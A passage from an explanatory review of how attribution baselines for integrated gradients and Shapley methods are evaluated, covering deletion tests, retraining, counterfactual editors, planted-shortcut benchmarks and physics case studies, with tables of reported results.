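No existing replacement removed information well without producing strange images. Many didn't work as blank inputs, because the network confidently predicted a class for most images made up entirely of the replacement. A generative model that repaints the removed area can put the evidence back. If a network recognises huskies by the snow behind them, for example, the model may replace the snow with more snow.

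Picard and colleagues propose making a separate replacement image for each network. Their program keeps the mix of coarse and fine patterns found in an average photograph, but shifts the patterns around until the activations in the network's last hidden layer are as close to zero as possible, so the final layer receives almost no information. The images differed widely across nine networks, and they removed information while being less unusual than the standard replacements.

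This is an improvement, but it doesn't make the test neutral. With zero activations, the final layer's constant terms still determine the prediction, and they may favour some classes. The image is also a fixed baseline, so in a linear model the test would favour an attribution that used the same image.

*Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines*, an older comparison, bears more directly on one baseline versus many because it changed the baseline and kept the method almost the same. The researchers ranked the pixels of 1,000 correctly classified photographs and removed the top-ranked ones, either by filling in the mean or by blurring. Averaging over training images and averaging over uniform noise both beat most of the alternatives. A single blurred baseline did just as well when the test also removed pixels by blurring.

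The linear example would lead us to expect the blurred baseline's success. The two averages also did well when the test used blurring, which matching does not explain as easily. This is some evidence for averaging, though it comes from one network and arbitrary settings for the amount of blur and noise. Every method used the same number of samples, which puts the averages at a disadvantage.

They also tried removing a whole box around the centre of the high-scoring area, because a pixel's neighbours reveal much of what it contained. All the baselines then did about equally well, and only slightly better than random scores. Random scores put the box near the middle of the image, which is where photographers tend to put the subject.

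### What the model never learned

Critics of these tests object that the model was not trained on images with pixels removed, so its output may fall because the image is unfamiliar rather than because useful information is missing. The same objection applies to attribution itself, which also evaluates the model on artificial inputs.

Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021) make the objection more precise in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*. For a given model, replacing the features undoubtedly caused the fall. But people expect an explanation to reflect what the model learned from data, and its response to unfamiliar inputs depends partly on its random starting weights.

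For example, suppose a model learns to judge the sentiment of single words and never sees a mask token in training, so its score for the mask is largely arbitrary. Two training runs might both give "superb" a score of 0.9, while one gives the mask 0.5 and the other gives it 0.8. The word's attribution would then be 0.4 in the first run and 0.1 in the second, although both models learned the same thing about the word.

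The researchers compared five ways of removing random words from the input of two language models, and used the drop in accuracy to gauge how unfamiliar the altered input was to the models. Mask tokens and blocking the model's attention lowered accuracy the least. All-zero embeddings gave accuracy up to 10.45 points lower than mask tokens did. Only one method uses many alternatives, by averaging the predictions over words filled in by another language model. Its accuracy was regularly more than 10 points below that of the best method.

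That last result is weak evidence against averaging. A filled-in word can be ordinary and still lead the model to a wrong prediction. If "lovely" replaces "dull" in a film review, accuracy falls because the evidence in the review has changed.

Hase and colleagues suggest training the model on altered inputs so that they become familiar. For every training text, they add a copy that keeps only 5 to 50 percent of the words and has the same label. This lowered accuracy on unaltered texts by 0.7 points on average and nearly eliminated the differences between the removal methods they tested with it.

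It also changed the test results. The table shows how many percentage points the model's confidence fell when the task was to judge how two sentences are logically related. For a good explanation, the fall is small when the test keeps only the selected words and large when the test removes them.

| Explanation | Keep only: ordinary model | Keep only: trained on fragments | Remove: ordinary model | Remove: trained on fragments |
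|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients, mask baseline | 43.8 | 32.9 | 34.0 | 43.2 |
| LIME | 20.0 | 27.1 | 82.2 | 75.3 |
| Best of many random sets of words | −1.5 | 15.4 | 87.4 | 84.6 |

LIME, which fits a simple linear model to the outputs for partly blanked texts, leads integrated gradients by 24 points in the first column but by only 6 in the second. Much of its lead therefore came from how the ordinary model handled fragments. For the last row, a program tried random sets of words and kept whichever scored best. The negative number means the ordinary model was more confident about a few selected words than about the whole text.

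Training a model on fragments would make a comparison of baselines fairer, because the result would depend less on how the test removes words. But the comparison would then apply to the newly trained model, so it couldn't show which baseline best explains a model already in use.

### Retraining after removal

Another answer is to remove the top-scoring features from the training data as well, train a new model and measure how much accuracy drops. The incomplete inputs then resemble the data the new model was trained on.

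This retraining test fails when features are correlated. Suppose two columns contain nearly the same information and the original model uses only the first. A correct attribution gives the first column a high score and the second a score of zero. After the test removes the first column, the new model learns to use the second and accuracy hardly falls, so the correct attribution does badly on the test. Conditional Shapley would do better because it gives credit to both columns, and the test would remove both. Retraining therefore favours scores that are true to the data over scores that are true to the model.

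The pattern of removed pixels can also reveal the image's class. If the test blanks out exactly the pixels of a bird, the new network can learn to recognise bird-shaped holes.

Bardhan, Neeraj and colleagues (2024), in *Constructing sensible baselines for Integrated Gradients*, retrained in the opposite way, by keeping only the top features. This is the particle-physics study that Martino and Tschiatschek cite in favour of averaging. Its network had to pick out collisions that produce a hypothetical heavy quark from background events, which are collisions that involve only known processes. The researchers simulated about a million collisions and ranked the features by integrated gradients in three ways:

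- from a baseline of zeros
- from 200 background events, about 20 from each of ten processes, with equal weight
- from the same 200 events, weighted by how often each process occurs

Zero represents absence poorly here because some of the features can never be zero, and an angle of zero is a particular direction. For each ranking, the researchers averaged the scores over 5,000 quark events and trained new networks on only the top features. Both averages led to more accurate networks than the zero baseline did, up to about 15 features. Beyond that there was little left to gain, since accuracy had levelled off at around 12 features. The weighted average did slightly better than the unweighted one.

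A physicist could also check some of the differences between the rankings. Jet masses hardly separate the quark events from the background, but the zero baseline and the unweighted average both ranked them among the top five features. The weighted average ranked them much lower.

This is useful evidence for someone choosing features for a search, but the experiment compares many realistic events with one unrealistic input, so the improvement could come from the realism or from the averaging. Testing a single typical background event as the baseline would have helped separate the two. Bardhan and colleagues also tried an ordinary ablation test but found no clear pattern, which they attribute to the many features with overlapping information.

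### Testing with fluent text

A test can avoid both strange inputs and retraining by rewriting the important words. Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh (2024), in *Counterfactuals As a Means for Evaluating Faithfulness of Attribution Methods*, trained language models as editors that fill in blanks so that a text fits a given label. The test blanks out the 10 percent of tokens with the highest attribution scores, and the editor fills them in to fit a different label. If the explained model's answer doesn't change, the test blanks out another 10 percent, up to half the text. The fewer tokens the editor has to replace to change the answer, the better the attribution.

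A text counted as off-distribution if the explained model gave it a lower probability than 99 percent of the original sentences. For a general-purpose model and one of the gradient methods, 95 percent of film-review sentences with mask tokens were off-distribution, compared with 1 to 8 percent of the edited sentences. Three different editors also gave similar rankings of the attribution methods, while mask tokens, deletion and the other usual replacements gave inconsistent ones.

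For a version of the model fine-tuned on the task, almost no altered text counted as off-distribution, whichever replacement the test used. Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh take this as a sign that the fine-tuned model tolerates altered text. However, fine-tuning can make a model's likelihoods worse at detecting unusual text, in which case the low percentages would be weak evidence of that tolerance.

On the fine-tuned model with one editor, ranking by gradient size needed 33.5 percent of the tokens. Integrated gradients did worse, needing 45.7 percent, slightly more than a random ranking at 44.6 percent. The researchers ran integrated gradients only with an all-zero baseline and five points along the line, so a better baseline or more points might have changed the result.

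The same test could compare one baseline with many, since it needs only a ranking. It would still favour baselines suited to finding what would have to change for the model to choose a different label. The researchers acknowledge that the editor may also change the answer through a quirk of the model.

### Tests with a known answer

All these tests measure the quality of scores indirectly because nobody knows the correct scores. Researchers can avoid this problem by building a case in which they know at least part of the answer.

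*Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* uses handwritten digits with a planted shortcut. A patch in the top left corner of each image has the brightness

255 × y / 9

where y is the digit. A network trained on these images was more than 99 percent accurate, and removing the patch confirmed that the network relied on it heavily. Expected gradients over the training images highlighted the patch. An edge detector, which ignores the network altogether, traced the digit instead and produced the map that people would find more convincing.

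The formula also implies that a black baseline must fail on the digit 0. The patch for that digit is black, so integrated gradients from a black image gives it a score of zero, even if the network uses only the patch. An average over training images can give the patch a nonzero score, because the other digits have brighter patches. A white baseline would fail in the same way on the digit 9. But a single grey whose brightness falls between those of two digits' patches would match none of the patches, so this case rules out black and white baselines but not all fixed baselines.

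Planted shortcuts can make other tests misleading too. One common test checks that an attribution method gives different maps for a trained network and one with random weights. The researchers scattered noise over each image, with an intensity that encoded the digit, and expected gradients gave maps that looked the same for an accurate network and a random one. The method would have failed the test even though it was correctly following the noise.

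Rao (2022), in *Towards Better Understanding Attribution Methods*, uses a weaker kind of known answer, namely whether a part of the input could have influenced the output. This can expose a method that gives credit to irrelevant features, as conditional Shapley does. But it can't show which baseline is best for integrated gradients or baseline Shapley, because both give an unused feature a score of zero with any baseline, and so do their averages over many baselines.

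Benchmarks that go further have to assume more about which explanation is correct. *Ground Truth Evaluation of Neural Network Explanations with CLEVR-XAI* (2020) tested integrated gradients with three fixed baselines, one black and two grey, on computer-generated scenes. It treats the object a question refers to as the correct explanation, which is right only if the network relies on that object. *Maximum Entropy Baseline for Integrated Gradients* (2022) reports that its own single baseline came close to the true explanations on toy datasets. That supports the baseline for those datasets, where the designers decided which explanations counted as true.

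### When the baseline seems not to matter

Stiller and colleagues concluded from two physical problems that choosing between a zero baseline and an average baseline had no meaningful effect on faithfulness, which seems to contradict all of the above. Yet the scores from the two baselines had little in common at the finest resolution. The table shows the faithfulness of the team's trained explainer, where 1 is perfect.

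| Problem | Regions | Zero baseline | Average baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flow through a porous material | 64 | 0.904 | 0.963 |
| Flow through a porous material | 1,024 | 0.950 | 0.985 |
| Diffusion with sorption | 64 | 0.947 | 0.996 |
| Diffusion with sorption | 1,024 | 0.994 | 0.915 |

Two such different sets of scores can both be faithful because the measure tests each set with the same baseline that produced it, either zeros or averages. It draws 10,000 random groups of regions. For each group, it sets all the other regions to the baseline and checks whether the group's scores add up to the resulting change in output.

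In the model x₁ + x₂, the zero baseline's scores of 5 and 4 and the average baseline's scores of 1 and 3 would both get a perfect 1 on this measure, although they rank the features in opposite orders. The deletion test uses the same replacement for every attribution, so it favours the baseline that matches that replacement. The measure avoids this bias by giving each attribution its own replacement, but it can't show which comparison is more useful.

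It measures how well separate scores can summarise the model's behaviour for a given baseline. This may explain the gap in the first row. A permeability of zero blocks the flow completely, so opening one region has little effect if its neighbours are still blocked. A single score per region describes such interactions poorly.

Stiller and colleagues recommend choosing the baseline by what it means physically. Zero is reasonable for temperature in their heat problem, where it represents a state without heat. For permeability they recommend an average, because zero would represent an obstacle that lets nothing through, not an absence.
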